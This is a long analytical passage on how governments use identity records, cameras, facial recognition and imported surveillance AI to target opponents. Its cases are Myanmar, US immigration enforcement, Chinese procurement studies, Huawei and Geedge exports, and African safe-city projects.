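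This may be why officers don't check everyone. Mee Mee, a medical student who had joined the strike movement, was travelling by bus when she saw a policeman at a checkpoint table entering details from ID cards into a tablet. The driver's assistant later told her that checking every passenger would have taken too long, so the policeman had picked young people from areas where the resistance is strong, such as Rakhine and Magway. He had therefore guessed who might be an opponent before he searched the database. Mee Mee was afraid the tablet would identify her, but nobody on the bus had any trouble.

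The list is also incomplete. Brokers with contacts in the administration will look a person up on it for a fee. A teacher in Yangon who had joined the strike paid one of them 70,000 kyat, about $16, and learned that his record didn't mention the strike. More checkpoints would not correct this false negative, because the missing information was about what he had done, not where he was.

### How much of PSMS is AI?

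Reports differ on how automated Myanmar's system is. Human Rights Myanmar's submission to the UN describes a system that integrates AI with digital ID cards and can identify someone from a photo of their face. Frontier Myanmar's sources said that in practice officials were only checking personal details against the database by hand. The magazine could not confirm who supplied the technology. Some reports name Russia and others the Chinese company Huawei.

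Human Rights Myanmar's later paper, *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar*, is more cautious, saying that the military's tools "reportedly" use advanced technology, "including perhaps facial recognition". The group has also acknowledged that outsiders' information comes from leaks, partner organisations and whistleblowers. It dates the system to March 2024, a year before the highway checks that Frontier Myanmar describes, so the accounts may differ partly because they describe different versions or different tools with the same name.

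The documented arrests do not depend on face recognition, because an officer can type in a traveller's ID number and find it on a wanted list. Face recognition is needed only if the traveller is using someone else's card.

More recent accounts describe the checks moving from roads into homes. In November 2026 DVB, a Burmese news organisation, reported that soldiers, police and immigration officials were entering houses in Yangon, photographing everyone inside and comparing their ID cards and household lists with data on a tablet. People close to the local administration said officials were looking for strikers, people linked to the resistance, anyone under an arrest warrant and anyone eligible for conscription. Residents said the checks intensified with each new intake of conscripts. The photos could be used for face recognition, but they don't show that such a system is in use.

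ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) is more confident that AI plays a part. It reports that AI-enabled cameras, combined with ID and biometric databases, have greatly expanded the military's ability to identify its opponents, but it doesn't estimate how many arrests the cameras led to. By the military's own count, the authorities detained more than 20,000 people for online content between 2024 and May 2026. ACLED notes that networks of the military's supporters watch social media for critics. These supporters may have contributed to more detentions than the cameras did, but the figures don't separate the two.

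### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The United States has far more data than Myanmar, but no single register of where everyone lives. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, hired the software company Palantir to build ImmigrationOS for about $30 million. ICE wanted the system to help officers choose whom to arrest and to track who had left the country. Its stated priorities were violent criminals, gang members and people who had overstayed their visas.

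The same spring, the tax authority agreed to help ICE find addresses. ICE asked about 1.28 million people, but the tax authority could match only about 47,000, or fewer than 4%, to its files. Many of the others had probably never filed a tax return, or had filed one with different details. In Henan, officials could apply a list of bank customers to the health code because both systems reliably identified the same people. The American agencies held far more data, but their records were much harder to match.

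One federal judge refused to block the tax agreement in May 2025, but in November another ruled that the tax authority had broken the law by handing over addresses and barred it from sharing more.

Faces can be easier to match than addresses. Officers use Mobile Fortify, an app that became publicly known in June 2025, to photograph someone in the street and search government photos for the same face. These include photos that border officials took of travellers to check their passports, so officers now use them to check people far from any border. Illinois and Chicago sued over the app in January 2026 and alleged that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. It is not known how many people officers arrested because of a scan.

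Licence-plate networks are a less clear test of whether cameras are necessary, because plate readers are themselves roadside cameras. They are useful to ICE because police in one town can search plates recorded in another. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, sells its cameras as a way to solve crimes, but in 2025 the news site 404 Media found that local police had run thousands of searches with an apparent immigration purpose. Illinois forbids its police to share plate data for immigration enforcement. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank and Cavedon, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Flock promised to read plates and ended up building a system that can track dissenters.

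ICE has also bought access to location data that phone apps collect for advertising and that brokers resell. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. It did not decide whether an agency may buy similar data. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have barred such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

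People disagree about whether any of this is repression. Defenders point out that Congress wrote the immigration laws, that officers are looking for people who may have no right to stay, and that a country must be able to find such people to enforce its own rules. Privacy International includes ICE among its examples of the authoritarian use of spyware, alongside agencies in Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Critics of plate readers and face scans also object that the tools record citizens and lawful residents, and that officers could just as easily use them to search for someone who had filmed an arrest.

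Both sides have a point. Whether ICE's searches count as repression probably depends on whom officers search for and whether a court can stop them, as it did in the comparison of London with Moscow. Both sides can still accept that ICE is using records collected for other purposes to search for people on a large scale.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the US military, was in a contract dispute over how far AI might extend such searches to Americans in general. The company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly on 26 February that the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work. Domestically, he was concerned that AI could automatically combine the records that agencies can legally buy, on a huge scale.

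The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. He said the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic refused these terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

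The main question is what counts as surveillance. If an agency buys a location dataset covering millions of people and asks a model to find everyone who attended certain meetings, Anthropic would call that mass surveillance. A government lawyer might call it the analysis of commercially available information. A promise to act lawfully doesn't rule it out, because the law doesn't prohibit the purchase. OpenAI, which made its own agreement with the Pentagon that week, soon added wording to rule out the deliberate surveillance of Americans through commercially acquired personal data, which suggests that a general promise to obey the law had not settled the matter.

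The Pentagon's argument about authority is serious because elected governments answer to voters and courts, and a company that refuses certain uses today could refuse others later for worse reasons. But Anthropic was free to decline a contract, and neither side's statement shows that the Pentagon had carried out or planned a search of this kind. The dispute is evidence about what the law permits and what AI makes affordable. The experiments in which language models identified the people behind anonymous traces for a few dollars each suggest that Amodei was not exaggerating how affordable such searches have become.

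### Wide but shallow

Henan and Myanmar are strong evidence that targeting doesn't require dense street cameras. Zhengzhou had cameras, but the red codes would have worked without them. QR posters at every door can fairly be called a very dense network of sensors, but they would not appear in a count of cameras per 1,000 residents. Myanmar's police operate without that density, using surprise checks at a limited number of places.

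An identifier that covers nearly everyone is harder to dispense with. The health code and PSMS both work because almost anyone an officer stops has an ID number, and because travelling without one is difficult. The state needs to know very little else about most people. To stop 1,317 depositors, officials only needed to know that each had money in a certain bank. The minimum in these cases was one reliable record for nearly everybody and a list of the people to look for.

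These cases involved far less data than saturation and came nowhere near predicting disposition. Nobody has shown that software chose the names on either list. The cases show that a government that already knows whom it dislikes can target those people without AI and without most of the data. They leave open whether AI needs dense data to pick out unknown opponents.

The time it took to turn records into targeting tools varied widely. Myanmar's military took about three years to move from paper files to tablets at highway checkpoints. The American tax authority handed over its first matches about four months after it agreed to share data. Zhengzhou's officials turned a disease-control system against depositors within three weeks of the late May protest, and may have spent much of that time deciding to do it. Building a register that can be reliably matched with other records, and putting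 people in place to enforce it, takes the most time. Once both exist, adding a new group of targets can take no longer than uploading a list.

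## Purchasing records inside China: whether unrest or density comes first

The authorities in East Jerusalem and Tehran added cameras after protests, but two cases are too few to tell whether unrest usually comes first. China is a good place to check because researchers can compare the dates of protests with the dates of police purchases, using the Ministry of Finance's database of government contracts.

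*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 344 prefectures, the level of government between a province and a county. It examines whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the companies that sell the software benefit from the work.

### Matching protests to contracts

The unrest figures come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. Beraja and colleagues found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, which they grouped into protests, demands (such as for material aid or a change of leader) and threats (such as to start a boycott).

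To measure purchases, they collected nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. This gave 28,023 contracts with police and other public-security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, most of the province's population.

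The basic method compares each prefecture with itself over time:

purchases(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + γ(i) + α(t) + controls + error

Here i is the prefecture and t is the quarter. γ(i) absorbs anything permanent about a prefecture, such as Beijing's size, and α(t) absorbs anything that affected all of China equally in that quarter. So β measures whether police buy more than usual just after their prefecture has had more unrest than usual. The regression also controls for local income, population, tax revenue and earlier AI purchases.

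Every 27 unrest events were followed by roughly one extra AI contract in the next quarter. In statistical terms, when unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back. This timing makes it less likely that the police were buying in anticipation of unrest, or were already buying more each quarter for some other reason.

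The conversion into contracts is rough because the article describes its measure as a number of contracts in one passage and as purchases per person in another. Its averages also imply nearly 20,000 unrest events, about twice the total it reports.

### Why the weather comes into it

Timing alone can't rule out a third cause. Suppose a chemical plant opens, residents protest against it, and the police buy cameras to guard the plant. The purchase would follow the protest even if the police ignored the protesters.

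Beraja and colleagues therefore needed something that changes the chance of unrest but has no other connection to police purchases, and they chose local weather. Suppose people in two cities are angry about the same thing on the same day, and a thunderstorm hits one of them. The storm may change how many people protest, but it has nothing to do with any chemical plant. If police purchases still follow the part of unrest that weather predicts, the plant is not a good explanation.

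The analysis used 18 weather variables, combinations of these, and whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. It included unrest elsewhere because weather can't affect a protest if nobody intended to hold one. LASSO, a statistical method, selected the combinations that best predicted unrest. The estimated effect of unrest on AI purchases was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

That range is probably too high. The method splits the data at random, and the published figures come from a single split. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 different splits, the median was 0.24, much closer to the ordinary estimate.

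The weather method also fails if weather affects purchases other than through unrest. For example, a city might buy cameras to monitor its roads after a storm floods a district. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon 2025) lists 194 potential problems like this in research that uses weather, and finds that plausible ones are often large enough to overturn published results. Mellon thinks this gives strong initial grounds to doubt every study that uses weather this way.

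Beraja and colleagues have a decent answer to the flood example. They found that weather did not predict police AI purchases when there was no unrest elsewhere. If floods led to purchases directly, they would do so whether or not another city was protesting. Controlling for local income and tax revenue also made little difference to the results. It seems fairly safe to conclude that unrest leads to purchases, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

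### Cameras follow unrest too

The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, and these purchases rose more than purchases of the software. The table shows how many standard deviations purchases rose in the quarter after a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest.

| What the police bought | Ordinary comparison | Weather method |
|---|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI | 0.20 | 0.35 to 0.38 |
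| Surveillance cameras | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Both together (AI contracts multiplied by cameras) | 0.67 to 0.68 | 0.97 to 1.07 |

The ordinary estimate is about 5,500 extra cameras, in prefectures that bought an average of about 2,100 a quarter. So in these data, sensor density partly results from the decision to control unrest.

This can badly mislead someone who uses cameras to predict repression. Suppose that 40 of 200 cities have had recent unrest. Thirty of those 40 buy many cameras, and so do 40 of the 160 quiet cities, mostly to manage traffic. Police later detain activists in half of the cities with unrest and in one in 20 of the quiet ones, regardless of how many cameras a city has. Someone who looks only at cameras will find detentions in 17 of the 70 cities that have many (24%) and in 11 of the other 130 (8%). Cameras appear to roughly triple the risk, but counting them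 doesn't improve the prediction once the observer knows which cities had unrest.

Camera purchases could be a useful warning where the government hides protests, because a sudden large order may be the only public sign of trouble. But police also buy cameras for many other reasons. An effect of 0.20 standard deviations means recent unrest directly accounts for only about 4% of the variation in AI purchases, and even for camera purchases it accounts for less than 20%.

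A city may also have many cameras because a manufacturer is nearby. In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the presence of local camera makers to predict which Chinese cities would install more cameras between 2014 and 2019. They found that crime fell more steeply in cities with denser networks, especially crime visible in public, so police may mostly use the cameras against thieves.

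Disorder can also lead to purchases across the country at once, which would not show up in the comparison between prefectures. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* links recent AI upgrades to a directive that the public security minister issued in 2024 after a string of violent attacks. Some agencies are keeping their old cameras and replacing only the computers that process the footage, so the upgrade would not show up in a camera count.

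Beraja and colleagues found that police hiring, unlike equipment purchases, fell in the year after a force bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Software may therefore replace some patrol officers, which supports the idea that governments can buy a partial substitute for a human surveillance network. However, the forces didn't necessarily shrink, and they already had plenty of officers to act on what the software found.

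### Whether the purchases reduce unrest

Police buy AI where there is unrest, and unrest tends to recur in the same places. Simply comparing prefectures that have more AI with those that have less could therefore make the technology seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked if weather that encourages unrest has a smaller effect in prefectures where police have already bought a lot of AI.

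Weather favourable to unrest came with a smaller rise in unrest where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable weather came with a rise of 0.92 standard deviations in unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, unrest rose by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. The effect of the weather fell by more than half where police had bought both more AI and more cameras, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

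In the combined result, prefectures with more AI and cameras had more unrest in average weather, and the estimates imply less unrest only when the weather is clearly more favourable than average. This is probably because police buy the equipment where they expect trouble. Its placement is therefore not random, even though the weather nearly is.

Beraja and colleagues tried to address this with a placebo test, checking for the same effect where there should be none. If prefectures with a lot of police AI were calmer only because their governments were competent or liked new technology, AI bought by schools, hospitals and public banks should also seem to reduce unrest. The estimate for those purchases was close to zero, at −0.04, compared with −0.23 for police AI. That is reassuring, but the police estimate is uncertain enough that the gap could partly be chance. In other checks, past unrest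 did not dampen the effect of weather, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the result.

A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It uses software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from China and compares their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, particularly where cameras were densest, but camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests.

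Cameras seemed to affect where people protested. In the most heavily monitored areas there were fewer protests within 200 metres of the cameras, and some may have moved 200 to 400 metres away. A count of cameras may therefore help predict which square protesters will avoid, but it is of little use for predicting how many protests the city will have.

Neither study shows how the software reduced protest. Police might use it to identify organisers in advance or arrest participants afterwards, or it might frighten people who have heard about it. The results are good evidence that facial recognition helps the Chinese state control protest, but they don't show that it can predict who will become a dissident.

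### Unrest that the news missed

GDELT relies on news reports, and Chinese protests rarely make the news. In *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, Göbel and Steinhardt (2022) documented 3,107 protests in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing between January 2014 and May 2016. Social media posts captured 93% of them, domestic news 1.3%, and English-language international news 0.8%, or 25 protests. Domestic news reported none of the 59 protests that challenged the regime.

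Beraja and colleagues argue that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, but the research they cite is about social media. Göbel and Steinhardt also found fairly light censorship on social media, except of protests against the regime. But they attribute the near-absence of protests from domestic newspapers, the kind of source GDELT uses, to censorship. The GDELT figures match counts from Radio Free Asia, but Radio Free Asia is also a news organisation and may miss the same small protests.

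Protests with at least 500 participants were far more likely than small ones to appear in international news, though they made up only 4% of the sample from the three cities. If the news had missed protests at random, the true effect of unrest on purchases would probably be larger than the estimate, but that inference doesn't hold when coverage depends on size. The purchasing result therefore mainly concerns prominent unrest, and local officials may have been responding to the embarrassing publicity as much as to the protest itself.

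The test of whether AI reduces unrest has a more serious problem, because police with better surveillance may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. The data would then show a fall in unrest that never happened. Beraja and colleagues report similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how politically sensitive they are. The conference paper's set of protests is probably better reassurance, because it contains far more events than the news reported.

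### What the contracts leave out

A signed contract doesn't mean a system works. ChinaFile concluded from its own collection of procurement notices that the coordination of China's cameras was "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain.

Beraja and colleagues also identify AI purchases by who sold them, and their list of sellers includes hardware companies such as Hikvision. Some of the contracts they count as AI may therefore be mostly for cameras. Their public-security category includes "smart city" offices, which buy systems for managing traffic as well as watching people.

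The main analysis covers contracts signed by prefectures and excludes those signed by provinces or the central government. In Xinjiang, provincial contracts make up almost 40% of public-security AI purchases. The analysis therefore covers Xinjiang poorly, even though the region has the best-documented population targeting in China, and it could miss a region-wide system such as the IJOP. If provinces buy equipment for their most restless prefectures, the study underestimates the response to unrest. It would also miss equipment that a province bought years ahead as part of a long-term plan.

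All the prefectures also share a ruling party, a national ID system and weak courts. This helps isolate the effect of unrest, but the study can't compare unrest with regime type or legal limits as a predictor. It also can't test whether dense data is necessary, because even the prefectures with the fewest cameras have detailed population registers.

### What the companies gain

Facial-recognition companies need many images to train their software, and police have them. A company that works for the police may be able to use what it learns from this data in products for other customers. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, compare this access to data to a government subsidy.

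Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first government contract came from a public-security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these companies had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers.

In the basic comparison, the companies again had an advantage of about ten products, this time over companies whose first contract came from a different kind of agency in a prefecture with as much unrest. The advantage fell to four and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value. It was also about four when they used weather to predict unrest, but that result was statistically significant.

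Public-security contracts also seem to help companies sell abroad. Such a contract raised the chance that a company would begin exporting by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. This is a large increase, since only about 1% of companies with these contracts exported at all, but the estimate rests on just 176 export deals found among all 7,837 companies.

It is less certain that the data is what helped the companies. They produced more tools for storing and managing large datasets after they won police contracts, which suggests that they received a lot of data. But a contract also brings money and political connections, and the study includes no direct observations of data transfers. Karpa and colleagues add that censorship and state control still hold back innovation in other ways, and they leave open which effect is stronger.

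If data from police work improves the software, one city's surveillance can reduce the amount of data another city needs, because a police force that buys a trained system doesn't have to film millions of people first.

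## Export records and what buyers do with the technology

Police can buy software that a company has already trained elsewhere, so sales records might give an earlier warning of repression than camera counts. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, lists 1,636 sales of surveillance AI between countries from 2008 to 2021 in its April 2025 version. The sellers were companies from 36 countries, and the buyers were in 136.

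### What counts as a deal

The researchers began with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 report on AI surveillance. Software extracted the seller, the buyer and the year from each source, and a research assistant checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an actual deal. The researchers then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report and of 2,878 surveillance companies listed in a financial database. To test the software, they read all 206 sources about Google that it had rejected, and found that it had missed two deals.

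A deal can be almost any size. The list includes a Huawei safe-city system in Laos and the security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge linking Hong Kong to Macau. The researchers found prices for only about 5% of the deals. Among these, the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the median contract from elsewhere $21.5 million, but the other 95% may be quite different. The list also includes sales to private companies, because governments often buy through them. It probably misses many secret sales, since it relies on public announcements.

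The list is therefore much better evidence of who trades with whom than of how much surveillance a country has. China has the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. For smart-city systems alone, China has 158 deals and Germany is second with 124.

### Who buys more, and compared with what

The table shows the average number of deals per country among the world's 100 largest economies. Strong democracies are the 48 countries that score at least 7 on Polity, a scale of regime types that runs from −10 to 10.

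| Supplier | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies buy more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries, probably in large part because they are richer and import more advanced technology of every kind. Using total imports to predict repression would therefore single out the wrong countries.

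Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robotic and genomic products. For each pair of countries and each type of good, they recorded whether any trade took place, and fitted

trade = β₀ + β₁ × weak + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (weak × AI) + controls + error.

"Weak" equals 1 if the buyer is a weak democracy or an autocracy, and "AI" equals 1 if the good is surveillance AI. The controls include the sizes of both economies and the distance between them.

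The estimate of β₁ was −0.038, which means that weak democracies and autocracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to buy other advanced goods from a given country. Adding the estimate of β₃, which was 0.033, reduces this gap to about half a percentage point for surveillance AI. Weak democracies and autocracies therefore import more surveillance AI relative to other technology, but after the adjustments they are about as likely to buy it as strong democracies are.

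Compared with its sales of other advanced goods, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or an autocracy than to a strong democracy. The US figure was −1.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Chinese estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 42 points, but the two exporters also differed clearly in a direct comparison.

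American companies' own rules don't seem to explain this. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have restricted such exports, and none did so before 2018. In deals from before 2018, Chinese sales still leaned towards weak democracies and autocracies, though by a smaller and less certain 17 points, and American sales leaned towards strong democracies by 23 points.

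### Buying in a year of unrest

The researchers also found that weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years with more unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in a country's chance of importing it that year, or 9 to 10 points after adjusting for each country's own trend. That is a large increase, since these countries averaged 2.2 Chinese deals over 14 years, which puts their chance of a deal in a typical year at about 16% at most.

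Imports of Chinese surveillance AI showed no sign of rising before the unrest, which suggests that governments weren't buying in anticipation. There was no rise with unrest in strong democracies, or in imports of American surveillance AI or other advanced goods from China. Imports of Chinese weapons did rise with unrest, which makes it more likely that governments wanted the AI for political control.

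This evidence is weaker than Beraja and colleagues' earlier finding that unrest leads Chinese police to buy AI. The new study uses yearly rather than quarterly data, and it doesn't use weather to isolate the effect of unrest. If a government signed a contract in March and protests broke out in November, the purchase would count as happening in a year of unrest even though it came before the protests. The simplest version of the 7-point estimate also narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

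The definition of unrest is also very broad, covering twelve kinds of event, including coercion and investigations. One sample headline is about police in Laos arresting eight activists who were planning protests. The measure therefore partly captures the government's own crackdown, and a government that is already arresting activists may buy surveillance AI as part of the same campaign.

This would still be useful for forecasting, since protests and arrests are signs that a purchase is more likely. But the study doesn't measure how much data each country already collected, so it can't show whether unrest predicts purchases better than collection density does.

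### Why the decline in elections may have another cause

Beraja and colleagues also found that elections became less fair in the countries that bought the most. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, an index of electoral quality fell by an extra 0.56 points in those that imported one standard deviation more Chinese AI during periods of high unrest. The index covers several aspects of elections, including whether the opposition can run and whether the media are biased. The difference is large, since the standard deviation of the index among such countries is about 0.6.

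The correlation doesn't show that the AI damaged the elections. A president determined to stay in power might harass the opposition, buy weapons and order face-recognition cameras. The researchers suggest that a move towards tighter control may explain both the imports and the decline. The timing doesn't rule this out, because they measured the change in elections from 2005–07 to about 2020. A country whose elections deteriorated in 2010 would still contribute to the correlation if it bought cameras in 2016.

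The same test on imports from the United States gave a similar figure, −0.67, though with much more uncertainty. If Chinese technology undermined elections more than American technology does, we would expect the American figure to be closer to zero.

Heavier buyers were also less likely to become democracies. One of the 21 countries with above-median imports during high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 with lower imports. But with only six transitions, the gap could be due to chance. If imports made no difference, one or none of the six would fall among the heavier buyers about 11% of the time.

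### What changed after Huawei arrived

A better way to study the effects is to follow each buyer before and after the equipment arrives, and to estimate what would have happened without it. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, did this for 153 projects that Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company, carried out in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The projects were worth about $1.6 billion in total, with a median of $1.2 million. Communications accounted for roughly 90% of the money.

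Their method, generalised synthetic control, first uses countries without a Huawei project to estimate trends that affect many countries at once. It then measures how closely each country with a project followed those trends before the project began, and uses this to predict how the country would have developed without the project. The estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and what happened.

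The outcomes are experts' ratings of four kinds of digital repression. The table shows the average effect of a project worth at least $1 million. Higher numbers mean more repression.

| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| Monitoring of social media | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Arrests for online content | 0.21 | −0.18 |

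All four effects in autocracies were statistically significant. Carter and Carter calculate that filtering, shutdowns and monitoring each rose by a fifth to a quarter of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, and that arrests rose by about a tenth of that gap. None of the effects in democracies was significant at this project size.

The evidence that democracies are safe is weaker for monitoring than for the other three outcomes. The estimated effect in democracies is half that in autocracies, but it is uncertain enough that the true effects could be the same. Monitoring is also the least visible of the four, so voters and judges who would object to an internet shutdown may not notice a government reading their posts.

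The experts may have assumed that a country with Chinese equipment must be repressive. Carter and Carter checked whether Chinese aid or weapons had the same apparent effect on the ratings, and found that neither did. They also got similar results using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on civil liberties. It is harder to rule out that some governments ordered Huawei equipment because they had just decided to become more repressive. That decision would not show up in their earlier history, so the method would count its effects as effects of the equipment.

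The results also provide little evidence about cameras. A government needs control over its networks to filter websites or shut down the internet, and a telecommunications company can provide that control. Only the arrests involve identifying individuals, and they rose the least.

Gagliardone (2020) found, more reassuringly, that more Chinese financing had not led to more authoritarianism in Africa. Both findings may be right, because an already authoritarian government can censor more websites without becoming a different kind of regime.

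A lot of imported equipment may never serve a repressive purpose. Carter and Carter cite research that found Huawei devices capable of inspecting internet traffic in 72 countries, and evidence that at least 18 of those countries had used them for censorship. A prediction of censorship in all 72 could therefore have been wrong for up to three-quarters of them. Carter and Carter also cite Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression and found that several governments imported such tools and then struggled to use them.

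Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects, shows how institutions can interrupt the process. In 2018 its president quietly created a unit that gathered confidential personal data from across the government. He later said the unit was meant to help design better policy. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned, and the president closed the unit.

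### Safe cities in Africa

The most complete figures on imported cameras in Africa come from a March 2026 report on 11 countries by the African Digital Rights Network and the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute. Nairametrics' *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (2026) lists the amounts for each country, and the last column divides spending by the number of cameras.

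| Country | Spending | Smart cameras | Spending per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $470 million | 10,000 | $47,000 |
| Mauritius | $456 million | 4,143 | $110,000 |
| Kenya | $219 million | 2,000 | $110,000 |
| Zambia | $210 million | 1,600 | $131,000 |
| Uganda | $189 million | 5,000 | $38,000 |
| Senegal | $167 million | 500 | $334,000 |
| Mozambique | $147 million | 450 | $327,000 |
| Egypt | $58 million | 6,000 | $10,000 |
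| Zimbabwe | $10 million | Unknown | – |
| Algeria | Unknown | 5,000 | – |
| Rwanda | Unknown | 849 | – |

The contracts cover items such as command centres, software and training as well as cameras, so Senegal's figure of $334,000 per camera is not the price of a single camera. Some of the public accounts are also incomplete. Inter Press Service reports that the researchers consider their total of $2 billion a minimum, partly because governments often keep this spending secret. According to Carter and Carter, Huawei's contract in Mauritius required the police and the national telecoms company to cite confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions.

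Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, has roughly three smart cameras per 1,000 residents, while Uganda, with about 50 million, has one per 10,000. But in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the report, named Uganda and Zimbabwe as the places where governments use facial recognition and related tools against activists, opposition leaders and protesters. He said this continues even after protests have ended. He gave no such example from Mauritius, which suggests that camera density doesn't determine political targeting, though abuse there could have gone unnoticed.

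Uganda's best-documented case depended very little on cameras. In 2018 police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who became the main challenger to President Yoweri Museveni. According to Carter and Carter, they then asked Huawei engineers who shared their office to help them use it, and the engineers helped them intercept his encrypted messages and track his location. Kampala's safe-city system was small then, with a 2015 plan for 20 cameras at ten locations. Uganda's $126 million face-recognition contract with Huawei came in 2019.

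In Mozambique, the authorities have reportedly installed smart cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. As in East Jerusalem, politics may have determined where the cameras went.

The cameras may also do little about crime. Wakabi said there was no compelling evidence that they had achieved their stated purpose in any of the 11 countries, and BusinessDay reports that the researchers found little sign of better prosecution rates. The cameras could still work, because CIVICUS notes that there is no independent evidence of their effectiveness, so perhaps nobody has measured it properly. In the best comparison available, from Chinese cities, crime fell more where camera networks were denser, but Chinese police have far more officers to respond to what the cameras show.

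### The Geedge leak and Pakistan's firewall

In September 2025 activists published more than 500 gigabytes of internal files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet filtering systems. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, co-founded the company. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among Geedge's clients, and reports that Geedge also ran test projects in Xinjiang and two other parts of China.

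Geedge's foreign clients need little expertise of their own because employees in China manage the systems remotely. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* adds that software updates can give foreign clients features that the company first tested in China. Global Voices reports that Geedge also shared information about its clients' internet users with students at a Chinese research laboratory. If the laboratory used this information to improve the product, surveillance in one client country may have made the system more effective in others.

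Drawing on the leak, Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* reports that operators in Myanmar could monitor 81 million connections at once. This figure measures traffic rather than people. Myanmar has only about 55 million people, many of them offline at any given moment, and a phone can open dozens of connections to load a single page. Still, the figure suggests that a large share of the country's internet use passes through Geedge's equipment.

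Pakistan is the best place to see what happens after such a purchase, because Amnesty International investigated both the equipment and its use. Amnesty's *Pakistan* (2025) describes a national firewall, WMS 2.0, that can block websites and the VPNs people use to get around censorship. A separate system, the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS), lets Pakistan's main intelligence service, the ISI, and other agencies access calls, text messages and records of the websites people visit. According to Amnesty's presentation in IETF's *Shadows of control*, all of Pakistan's internet providers have LIMS, and mobile companies must install it to get a licence.

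JURIST's *Investigation ties foreign companies to Pakistan mass surveillance system* (2025) traces LIMS to Utimaco in Germany and Datafusion in the United Arab Emirates. Pakistan's firewall combines Geedge's technology with hardware from Niagara Networks in the United States, software from Thales in France, and servers that Sandvine, a Canadian company, had previously sold. Thales replied that it "has nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's product, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

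Pakistani authorities have used the firewall for political censorship. Asia News Network's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* reports that they blocked the websites of PTI, the main opposition party, and of its election candidates, as well as an investigative news site. This differs from population targeting because the authorities can block a website without knowing who reads it.

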